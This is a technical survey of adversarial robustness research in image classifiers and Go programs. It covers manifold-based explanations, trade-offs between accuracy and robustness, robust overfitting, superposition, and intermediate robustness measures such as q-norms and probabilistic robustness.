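In many dimensions, small weights are enough to tilt the decision boundary strongly. Suppose a linear classifier gives weight 1 to the useful direction and 0.1 to each of 3,000 directions in which the data never vary. A point that is 1 unit from the boundary along the useful direction is then only 1/√(1 + 30) ≈ 0.18 from the boundary's nearest point. Test accuracy is unaffected, since the extra weights multiply values that are always zero. The two-layer networks studied by Melamed and colleagues have extra weights of this kind, left over from initialization.

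Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed a different model in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). In this model, training first brings the decision boundary close to the whole image manifold, then bends it into shallow dimples that put each class's images on the correct side. The boundary runs alongside the manifold instead of cutting across it at an angle, so a short step perpendicular to the manifold moves almost every image into the other class.

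Both accounts predict that the nearest errors lie in directions off the manifold, as Kindermans and Staats found. Stutz and colleagues measured perturbations nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but this result doesn't distinguish between the accounts, especially as random perturbations are nearly perpendicular too. Both accounts are incomplete, because some networks, such as those trained on the spheres, make errors on the manifold and so must have a boundary in the wrong place there.

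### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues approach the same problem through the network's predictions. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images x with p(c|x) > 0.9. For the class "cat", this set contains every image the network classifies as a cat with high confidence, including images that look like static to a person, so it differs from the data manifold.

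To sample it, they start from random noise and repeatedly change the image in the direction that raises the probability of c, until that probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting set of samples, chiefly with the participation ratio

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their jth principal component. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

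The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for the real images of a class. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, gave similar values for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between the values for networks and real images exponential misalignment between networks and people, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that this gap explains adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly all of image space is close to every image.

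They tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, down to a ratio of about 250 for the most robust. The search also had to move farther from random noise to reach the lower-dimensional manifolds. Distances from real images of other classes were slightly shorter but followed the same order.

The correlation between dimension and distance is clear, but part of it comes from how the samples were made. The class probability is a continuous function of the image, so if it exceeds 0.9 at one point, it does so throughout some small ball around that point. The perceptual manifold of every network, however robust, therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions. Networks differ in how widely their samples are spread, which depends on the sampling. In a fragile network, a small change to any noise image is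 enough to reach the threshold, so the samples stay close to the original noise, which varies equally in all directions. A robust network requires a larger change, which reshapes the image.

The 0.9 threshold is another difficulty. Robust networks typically give a correctly classified test image a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give at least 95%. The threshold therefore selects unusually extreme images for robust networks and routine ones for ordinary networks. Merely rescaling the logits also changes the perceptual manifold, as it does the Jacobian norm.

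Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a toy model, but the distances in it remain larger than adversarial perturbations. They treat the perceptual manifold as an ellipsoid at a random position and show that its expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as its dimension rises to 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 permits.

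For one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the search turned random noise into a recognisable horse, dog and deer. These came from the network's classes with the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140. Most other samples looked like noise, even for robust networks. So the best adversarial training seems to bring some of a network's classes closer to the real data, although the network wasn't trained to reduce their dimension.

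### Photographs that are hard without any attack

Some natural photographs fool networks without any perturbation. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 such photographs, in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They gathered pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from the web and discarded every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. The remaining pictures also fooled networks that were not used in the selection. For example, a DenseNet-121 classified only about 2% of them correctly.

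These images are photographs, so in the plainest sense they are on the manifold of photographs. They also form a fixed test set, unlike the errors found by an attack. Later models improved on this set without any adversarial training. CLIP reached 77% accuracy in 2021, and Google's CoCa reached 90% in 2022. The images were selected adversarially against only one older network, so a high score now means that a model handles unusual photographs well.

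Such gains don't carry over to perturbations. Salvatore and colleagues note that adversarial examples still fool CLIP, although it classifies most of ImageNet-A correctly.

### Which attacks the phrase describes

Novak and colleagues had perturbed images in mind when they wrote of "a very small, adversarial subset of the data manifold", but the description fits ImageNet-A better. It also fits errors found by searching an exact latent space, as on the spheres and in Kindermans and Staats' curves. It doesn't fit ordinary pixel attacks on FONTS or on those curves, which succeed mostly by producing images that the data distribution would never contain. The same is probably true of ordinary attacks on photographs, but this is not proven.

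Ordinary adversarial images are on the data manifold if it is defined loosely enough. *OMG-ATTACK* (2023) defines a class's manifold as every image that a perfect classifier would assign to that class. A frog image with an invisible perturbation still shows a frog, so it stays on the manifold. But this definition also includes a small ball around almost any photograph, so the manifold has as many dimensions as an image has pixel values. It is no longer the thin region around which the data cluster, and accuracy on a random test set is weak evidence of accuracy on most of it.

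Under the strict definition, robustness to pixel attacks depends on a network's outputs for images near the data manifold but off it, not on its performance on a subset of the data. Two networks can agree on every natural image and still give quite different outputs for these nearby images.

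## Does better typical performance bring adversarial robustness with it?

Better typical performance does not by itself make a network robust. A network trained in the ordinary way can classify almost 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and still have a robust accuracy of zero. But among networks that share a training method, the more accurate ones often resist attacks better. Two of the three works that Novak and colleagues cited when they qualified their claim report such correlations. Robust accuracy also depends on conditions that barely affect ordinary accuracy, such as how long training runs and how the images encode brightness.

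### Ensemble robustness and test error

Zahavy, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Ensemble Robustness and Generalization of Stochastic Deep Learning Algorithms*, build on an earlier theorem by Xu and Mannor. Divide the space of inputs into K cells. If a network's loss at a training point is always close to its loss everywhere else in the same cell, the network's average loss on new data will be close to its average loss on the training data. Few deep networks meet this condition, so Zahavy and colleagues relax it. Training involves randomness, such as the choice of initial weights, and they require only that the largest change in loss within a cell be small when averaged over repeated training runs. Let ε̄ be an upper limit on that average. For n training points and a loss between 0 and M, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

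|test loss − training loss| ≤ √((Mε̄ + 2M²/n)/δ).

The theorem shows that robustness leads to typical generalisation, but not that a network which generalises well must be robust. Its condition is also very strict. With M = 1, 50,000 training points and 95% confidence, it guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if ε̄ is below about 0.0005. A second theorem depends on the number of cells, and it gives the same guarantee only if no more than about 350 cells cover all possible images. Such cells are far larger than the perturbation balls used to measure adversarial robustness. Zahavy and colleagues say they did not intend to give tight guarantees, and they rely on experiments to support the connection.

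They trained networks with three fully connected layers on MNIST and on notMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Bayes-by-backprop, which learns a probability distribution over weights and draws networks from it, each with and without adversarial training. For each combination of settings, they took five networks, moved every training image a fixed distance along the loss gradient, and recorded the largest change in loss on any image. On MNIST, this quantity correlated with test error as follows:

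| Training method | Trained on attacks? | Correlation, average of five networks | Correlation, single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | No | 0.861 | 0.836 |
| SGD | Yes | 0.857 | 0.852 |
| Bayes-by-backprop | No | 0.736 | 0.637 |
| Bayes-by-backprop | Yes | 0.903 | 0.842 |

The networks in each row are similar, differing only in layer width, learning rate and, where it applies, the size of the training perturbations. The link also holds under adversarial training, although the size of those perturbations may have affected both robustness and test error.

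But the measure records how much a single-step attack changes the loss at training images, whether or not the label changes, so it is not robust accuracy. The training perturbations were also at most 0.5 in Euclidean length, whereas Gilmer and colleagues found errors at an average distance of 1.3 from MNIST images for an ordinary convolutional network. Zahavy and colleagues themselves conclude that a network can generalise well and still be fragile to specific adversarial examples, which is close to what Novak and colleagues claimed.

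### Accuracy under attack across architectures

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured how many percentage points of accuracy an attack removes as its size ε grows. For small ε, the drop in accuracy was roughly proportional to ε. It followed a power law with an exponent between 0.9 and 1.3 for standard gradient attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The exponent was still 1.2 for attacks on the training images of a network that had memorised random labels for MNIST. That network had learned nothing that generalises, so the curve's shape can't depend on good generalisation.

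Their explanation starts from the gap between the two highest logits. To first order, an attack shrinks this gap in proportion to ε, so an image fails when its gap is smaller than some multiple of ε, and the images with the smallest gaps fail first. If the gaps are spread fairly evenly near zero, the share of images that fail grows in proportion to ε.

A more accurate network probably has fewer near-ties, which would make it more robust to very small attacks. At ε = 0.2/255, every ImageNet model that Cubuk and colleagues tested lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of accuracy. NASNet-A, the most accurate, lost less than two models adversarially trained with a single-step attack. But those two models did better than NASNet-A against larger attacks, and a change of 0.2/255 is only a fortieth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit and would disappear if the image were rounded to whole colour levels.

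Cubuk and colleagues compared 9,360 CIFAR-10 networks produced by an automated search that rewarded accuracy under attack. They trained each network for ten epochs on 25,000 images, using a single-step attack to alter half of every batch. Accuracy under a single-step attack of 8/255 correlated strongly with clean accuracy but only weakly with the number of parameters. Larger networks may therefore have seemed more robust in earlier studies because they were more accurate.

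All these networks learned from the same data by the same procedure, so differences in data or procedure don't explain the correlation. Part of it is automatic, though, because a network's accuracy under attack can't exceed its clean accuracy. If one network classifies 40% of clean images correctly and another 85%, the first can't have a robust accuracy above 40%. The survey also contains no ordinarily trained networks. For those, the usual limit of 8/255 reduces robust accuracy to about zero at any level of clean accuracy, so there is almost no variation in robust accuracy to correlate with clean accuracy.

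Clean accuracy predicted accuracy under attack less well among the best networks. Networks with clean accuracy above 85% differed by up to 22 percentage points in accuracy under attack, although the standard deviation was only 2.6 points. In a second search that used multi-step attacks during training, Cubuk and colleagues found a network with 93.2% clean accuracy and 50.1% accuracy under a multi-step attack. It was 17% more accurate under that attack than an architecture selected for clean accuracy alone, and it had fewer parameters.

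### Robust learning can need more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study a task on which one example is enough for high accuracy but not for robustness. Each input x has d coordinates and a label y of +1 or −1. It comes from a Gaussian with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in every coordinate, where θ is an unknown vector of length √d. The coordinates of θ therefore have a typical size of 1, and the noise is larger, with σ = c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c.

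A learner who sees one example can use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights equal θ plus noise. On a fresh input, the product of w with the input, multiplied by the correct label, has three parts:

- a signal of ‖θ‖² = d;
- noise of order σ√d from the products of θ with the two noise vectors;
- noise of order σ²√d = c²d from the product of the two noise vectors with each other.

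For large d, the last part dominates the noise, and the error rate is about Φ(−1/c²). This is below 1% if c is less than about 0.65, however many dimensions there are.

An ℓ∞ attacker who changes every coordinate by ε can reduce the score by ε times the sum of all |wᵢ|. With one example, most of each weight is noise of size σ, so this sum is about 0.8σd, which exceeds the signal, d, by a factor that grows as d^(1/4). Averaging yx over n examples shrinks the noise in the weights to σ/√n. The attacker can then reduce the score by about εσd/√n, which stays below the signal only if n is at least of order ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

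A numerical case makes the difference clearer. Take d = 3,072, c = 0.5 and every coordinate of θ equal to 1 or −1, so that σ is about 3.7. The table gives the change per coordinate that reduces the average score to zero and so causes errors on about half of all inputs:

| Training examples | Change needed per coordinate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.00 |

When trained on one example, the classifier errs on only about one in 10,000 new inputs, but changing those inputs by less than a tenth of the size of the noise makes it misclassify half of them. Training on more examples hardly improves its ordinary accuracy, but it triples the size of the change an attacker needs.

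Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learning method can do much better. When θ comes from a standard Gaussian distribution, any algorithm with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error rate of nearly one half. In the proof, the attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the training data, then subtracts it from inputs of one class and adds it to inputs of the other. This removes everything the examples revealed about the difference between the classes. If no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε in magnitude, the perturbation is within the attacker's limit, and the learner can only guess.

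The result depends on the type of data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. One example again gives high ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it is robust after a single example. In experiments on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, adding a thresholding layer likewise greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robust accuracy. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

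In further experiments, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. The networks always needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. On SVHN, more data kept improving accuracy under attack well after ordinary accuracy had levelled off.

### Network size

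In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) study how large a network must be to be robust, rather than how many examples it needs. If images of different classes are far enough apart, a ReLU network with about N·d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can classify N training images of dimension d correctly under every allowed perturbation. For CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million parameters. But robust accuracy on new inputs can require a much larger network, whose size grows exponentially with d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

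The proof constructs such a dataset. Its points lie on a regular grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, and each point has an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one label and slightly below ½ for the other, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate makes no errors. But an attacker can move any point's last coordinate to exactly ½, where it no longer indicates the label. A robust classifier therefore has to memorise the label of each grid position.

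The number of positions grows exponentially with the dimension. A spacing of 0.2 gives five values per coordinate and nearly two million positions in ten dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the theorem implies that a network needs about 10³⁵⁸ parameters, up to a constant factor, to keep its robust error rate from exceeding a fixed positive constant. The result extends from ReLU networks to other common kinds of model.

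The theorem proves that networks of any practical size can be accurate without being robust, but it doesn't prove that this is true of networks trained on photographs. The labels on the grid are arbitrary, so a robust classifier has no pattern to learn, whereas neighbouring photographs of frogs have much in common.

Li and colleagues also give an upper bound on the network size needed for robustness when the data lie on a k-dimensional manifold. This size is at most exponential in k rather than d, up to a factor of log d in the exponent. Some exponential growth in k is unavoidable in the worst case. For MNIST, they cite an estimate of about ten dimensions, compared with 784 pixels. But their definition of robustness on a manifold counts only perturbations that stay on it, so the upper bound doesn't cover ordinary pixel attacks, most of which probably leave the manifold.

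*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) connects fitting with generalising. If fitting a training set robustly is much harder than fitting it in the ordinary way, robust accuracy on new data has an upper limit, which may be low.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse, after they have fitted their training data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks behave differently. Robust error on the test set falls at first, drops suddenly when the learning rate is reduced, and then rises while robust loss on the training set continues to fall. They call this robust overfitting, and it occurred on every dataset they tried:

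| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust error on them during training and kept the network with the lowest error. This recovered almost all of the lost robustness. With early stopping, the basic method of Mądry and colleagues matched TRADES, a newer form of adversarial training that had seemed substantially better. Much of the apparent progress from new methods had come from choosing when to stop training.

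Penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation reduced the problem, but none of them did better than early stopping. Larger networks had lower robust error, but each still became less robust with further training. Of the additions tested, only more data clearly improved on early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier reduced a smaller network's lowest robust test error from 46.7% to 40.2%.

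Habits from ordinary training are therefore risky to carry over to adversarial training. Training until the loss stops falling is usually harmless for typical accuracy, but it can lower an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by eight percentage points on CIFAR-10 and more than twenty on ImageNet.

### The same task with different pixel values

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) changed the images instead of the network. They begin with an argument that involves no training, about images whose d pixels are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one task, an image's class depends on whether its first pixel exceeds ½, and in another, on whether the average of all its pixels does. Both tasks have a perfect classifier.

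An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can fool the first classifier only when the first pixel is within ε of ½. This is true of a fraction 2ε of images, or about 6% at ε = 8/255. The second classifier depends on the sum of the pixels. For d = 3,072, this sum has a standard deviation of √(3,072/12) = 16, and the attacker can shift it by 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96, or six standard deviations. Almost every image is that close to the boundary and therefore vulnerable. A classifier with perfect accuracy can thus be vulnerable on about 6% of images or on almost all of them.

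Ding and colleagues then altered real images in ways that preserve their content. For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes each colour value x towards 0 or 1. The new value is

½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p),

where p = 2 leaves the image unchanged and larger values of p make it more extreme. At p = 16, a value of 0.6 becomes about 0.91 and a value of 0.4 becomes about 0.09. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on the same version.

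With ordinary training, clean accuracy stayed near its original level up to p = 16. With adversarial training, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7% over the same range, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Smoothing MNIST images lowered robust accuracy with little change in clean accuracy. Even adjusting the brightness curve of CIFAR-10 images, as a camera might, changed robust accuracy considerably.

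A comparison between Fashion-MNIST and a version that keeps only the edges of each garment reverses the usual order:

| Images | Ordinary training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The edge images contain less information and are harder to classify, but a network can classify them much more robustly.

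A fixed limit on the perturbation explains part of this. Saturation at p = 16 increases the difference between pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 about fourfold, while the attacker can still change each value by only 8/255. To test whether the distance between classes explains the whole effect, Ding and colleagues rescaled versions of MNIST until this distance was the same. At a distance of 7.12, attacks left the network's prediction unchanged on 91.3% of smoothed images, 94.6% of rescaled original images and 98.6% of rescaled black-and-white ones. The distance between classes matters, but so does something else about the distribution of pixel values, and Ding and colleagues did not find a complete explanation.

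### Features that predict well but break easily

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, show how training for average accuracy can leave a network fragile, using a simple model in which high accuracy requires fragility. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct label (+1 or −1) with a probability of, say, 95%. It also has d weak features, each Gaussian with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1.

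A single weak feature is almost useless when η is small, but the average of all d weak features has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, a classifier that uses the average is correct with probability Φ(3), or about 99.9%. For d = 3,072, η is about 0.054. An attacker who changes each weak feature by 2η, or about 0.11, reverses their means and reduces the classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate, and perturbations of this size don't affect it.

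Ordinary training encourages a classifier to use the weak features because they raise accuracy by almost five points, while adversarial training encourages it to ignore them. Unlimited data would fix the shortage of examples that Schmidt and colleagues describe, but it would not remove this conflict, because even a classifier built from the exact distributions would have to give up either some accuracy or some robustness.

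Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real networks rely on such features. They picked a random target class for each CIFAR-10 image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, nearly all the new labels look wrong, since a picture of a dog may be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, compared with 10% for guessing.

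The new network can't have learned this from the visible content, which had no relation to the labels. It must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in natural images and help to predict their class. At least some adversarial perturbations therefore exploit features that improve typical generalisation, so a network may become more accurate by learning to use the same features that an attacker can manipulate.

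*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. This overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

Overlap between feature directions can make a network stable on average but fragile in the worst case. Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions represents 1,000 features along random directions, and the network reads out one of them linearly. The overlap between two such directions has a root-mean-square size of about 0.1 and an average magnitude of about 0.08. An attacker who can alter the other 999 features can choose the sign of each change to match the sign of that feature's overlap with the one being read. Changing each by 0.0125 then shifts the reading by 999 × 0.08 × 0.0125, or about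 1, as much as fully switching on the feature itself. With random signs, the same changes shift it by only about 0.04. If all the directions were perpendicular, neither kind of change would affect the reading.

In the paper's experiments on small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. Adversarial training also affected superposition in a ResNet-18. The experiment that changed superposition directly is the best evidence that superposition causes fragility, but it covered only the artificial networks. In the ResNet-18, adversarial training may have changed robustness and superposition independently.

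The accounts by Ilyas and colleagues and by the superposition paper are partly compatible. A weak pattern may help predict the class, or it may affect the output only because its direction overlaps with that of another feature. If the network stops responding to the pattern, it loses useful information only in the first case.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

A common reply is that accuracy and robustness conflict only because current data, networks and training methods fall short. Li and colleagues attribute the main argument to Yang and colleagues (2020), who observed that images of different classes in standard datasets are usually much farther apart than the perturbations in use. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class is then both accurate and robust. With A and B as the sets of all possible inputs in two classes, it can use the sign of

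(d(x, B) − d(x, A)) / (d(x, A) + d(x, B)),

where d(x, A) is the distance from x to the closest point of A. If the sets are at least 2ε apart, no perturbation shorter than ε changes the answer.

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, accuracy and robustness still conflict because the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues object that such models leave out the separation between classes found in real data. The formula proves that a robust classifier exists, but it requires knowing every possible image of each class, not only the training images. Li and colleagues' theorem shows that a network of moderate size may be unable to represent this classifier. Neither result determines whether such a network could represent one for photographs.

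Progress on CIFAR-10 supports the view that much of the trade-off is not inherent. In 2017, Cubuk and colleagues' best network reached 50.1% accuracy under a multi-step attack. The top entry on RobustBench has nearly the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 73.71%. The true difference is probably larger, since RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which is stronger than the 2017 attack. The top entry's clean accuracy is also only about one percentage point below that of the leaderboard's ordinarily trained network.

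The same figures are evidence that typical accuracy does not bring robustness with it, because these two networks differ by more than twenty points in robust accuracy. Closing the remaining gap may take far more data, since training one network to about 74% robust accuracy took 6,000 times as many images as the CIFAR-10 training set contains.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides a test that doesn't involve images or small perturbations. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the adversary.

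The adversary won with legal moves that exploit a specific weakness. It lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounds the ring KataGo has formed. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. People have learned the method and beaten strong programs with it, without computer help during the game.

Here the attacker chooses the whole input, one move at a time, instead of making a small change to a given input. The positions are all legal, but these rings almost never appear in games between strong players. Suppose the weakness decides one ordinary game in 10,000. Removing it would raise the program's usual win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so ordinary play gives little incentive to fix it. But an adversary who can create the position in nearly every game wins nearly all of them. Novak and colleagues were writing about images, but their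 phrase about performance on a small adversarial subset describes this case well.

Attempts to fix this weakness have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions of this kind, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring. The programs had learned to handle the examples they had seen, but not a general rule for judging when such a group is safe.

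## What can be measured between the average and the worst case?

Measures between the average and the worst case include the fraction of an input's perturbations that cause errors, the damage done by the worst 1% of perturbations, and how closely noise must match an adversarial perturbation before it causes errors. An average can miss a rare failure like KataGo's, and a successful attack shows that a failure exists but not how often it would happen by chance. Most of these intermediate measures are closer to the average than they appear, because in thousands of dimensions even a one-in-a-million random perturbation is much less damaging than one chosen by an attacker.

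### Norms of the loss

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, put both extremes on one scale. For an input x and a loss ℓ, they compute

‖ℓ‖_q = (𝔼[ℓ(x + δ)^q])^(1/q),

where the average runs over random perturbations δ, for example a uniform distribution over a perturbation ball. At q = 1 this is the mean loss. A higher power gives large losses more weight, so the value approaches the maximum as q grows. Suppose the loss is 10 on one perturbation in a million and 0.01 on all the others:

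| q | ‖ℓ‖_q |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 8.7 |
| Limit as q grows | 10 |

At q = 10, for instance, the rare perturbation contributes 10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁴, whose tenth root is 2.5.

A region with probability v and loss M raises the norm to at least M · v^(1/q). For a one-in-a-million region, this lower bound reaches half of M when q ≈ 20. Adversarial regions can be far smaller. Sutton and colleagues' bound for CIFAR-10 gave probabilities below 10⁻¹⁹⁰, which would require q above 630.

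Random sampling can't estimate the norm at such values of q, because it almost never draws the perturbations that dominate the average. Rice and colleagues use path sampling instead. Write z(t) for the average of ℓ^t over the perturbations. The derivative of log z(t) with respect to t is the average of log ℓ under a tilted distribution, in which each perturbation's density is multiplied by ℓ^t. Since z(0) = 1, integrating from 0 to q gives

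log ‖ℓ‖_q = (1/q) ∫₀^q 𝔼ₜ[log ℓ] dt,

where 𝔼ₜ is the average under the tilted distribution. The procedure starts with ordinary random perturbations at t = 0 and raises t in small steps, so the samples drift towards perturbations with higher losses. The estimate is the geometric mean of all the losses along the way. To draw the samples, Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the loss with some randomness and bounces off the sides of the ball.

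They compared three CIFAR-10 networks on perturbations of up to 0.03 per colour value. The last column is the loss under projected gradient descent:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

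The adversarially trained network has the highest loss at q = 1 and the lowest from q = 100 upwards, so the best network depends on how much weight rare perturbations are given. For the ordinary network, random sampling with 500 draws gave only 1.216 at q = 1,000, about a quarter of the path-sampling estimate.

Even q = 1,000 is far from the worst case. By Markov's inequality, the loss exceeds a level t with probability at most (‖ℓ‖_q/t)^q. If an image has a norm of 5 at q = 1,000, losses above 10 have probability at most 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰¹, yet the attack reached an average loss of 18. The true probability may be higher, because path sampling can miss high losses and so underestimate the norm.

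The gap is much smaller when the perturbation has few dimensions. Rice and colleagues also flipped, rotated, rescaled and cropped CIFAR-10 images at random. For an ordinarily trained network at q = 1,000, random sampling gave 3.865 and path sampling gave 4.889, while the highest loss they found averaged 5.625. A few hundred random draws can cover a handful of parameters fairly well, but not 3,072 separate colour values.

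The norm measures loss rather than errors, so rescaling the logits changes it without moving a decision boundary. The Jacobian norm has the same drawback. Training with the norm also takes a lot of computation. On MNIST, the loss under attack was 11.649 after ordinary training, 1.646 after training on path-sampling estimates at q = 1,000, and 0.270 after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found it difficult to train on path-sampling estimates because of the number of samples required.

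### Tolerating a fraction of errors

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, ask for correct answers on all but a small fraction ρ of perturbations. For a classifier h, they minimise

P₍ₓ,ᵧ₎[ P_δ(h(x + δ) ≠ y) > ρ ].

The inner probability is the error rate over perturbations of one input, and the outer probability is the share of inputs whose error rate exceeds ρ. At ρ = 0, an input fails if its error rate is above zero, which is nearly the worst-case definition.

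For a general loss, the corresponding quantity is the smallest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. Unlike the q-norm, it can change abruptly. In the example above, it is 0.01 when ρ is at least one in a million and 10 when ρ is smaller.

Such a quantile is hard to optimise, so Robey and colleagues train on an upper bound, the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. Finance uses the same quantity under the name conditional value at risk. It equals

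min over α of { α + 𝔼[max(ℓ − α, 0)]/ρ }.

For each image, the algorithm draws random perturbations and adjusts the threshold α until about a fraction ρ of the losses lie above it. It then updates the network using only those losses. Finding α is a convex problem in one variable and requires no gradient with respect to the image, so the method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training. But with ρ = 0.01, 100 draws contain on average only one perturbation with a loss above α.

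On CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 8/255 per colour value, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under noise | Images with at least 99% of perturbations harmless | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| On random perturbations | 94.21% | 91.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| On the q-norm | 85.07% | 84.41% | 74.76% | 3.24% |
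| Adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The new method did best on the measure it was designed for and kept almost all of the clean accuracy. But an attack within the same ball made the network misclassify more than 99% of images. The comparison with noise training is weaker evidence, because noise training did not improve accuracy even under noise.

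The half-space model explains why tolerating 1% of errors makes the task much easier. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.018 per colour value. At a 1% error rate, a flat boundary is 2.33 × 0.018 ≈ 0.042 from the image, less than a tenth of RobustBench's ℓ₂ limit. A network can therefore pass this test with its boundaries very close to the data.

Robey and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers of two Gaussian classes, with perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ₂ ball of radius ε. For any fixed ρ above zero, the best achievable error under their measure exceeds the best ordinary error by an amount that shrinks as 1/√d, but at ρ = 0 the difference doesn't shrink. It shrinks for ρ above zero because a flat boundary has to be only about εΦ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d from an input for no more than a fraction ρ of the ball to cross it. In 3,072 dimensions, this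 distance is 4% of ε for ρ = 0.01 and less than 9% for ρ = 10⁻⁶. The conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears here largely because the requirement is much weaker than at ρ = 0.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods in *PRBench*, using 229 models, seven datasets and ten network designs. They found instead that, in most cases, adversarial training improved performance under random perturbations more than methods designed for that purpose, and it also improved performance under attack. The specialised methods had higher clean accuracy and smaller gaps between training and test performance, but were less robust to attacks.

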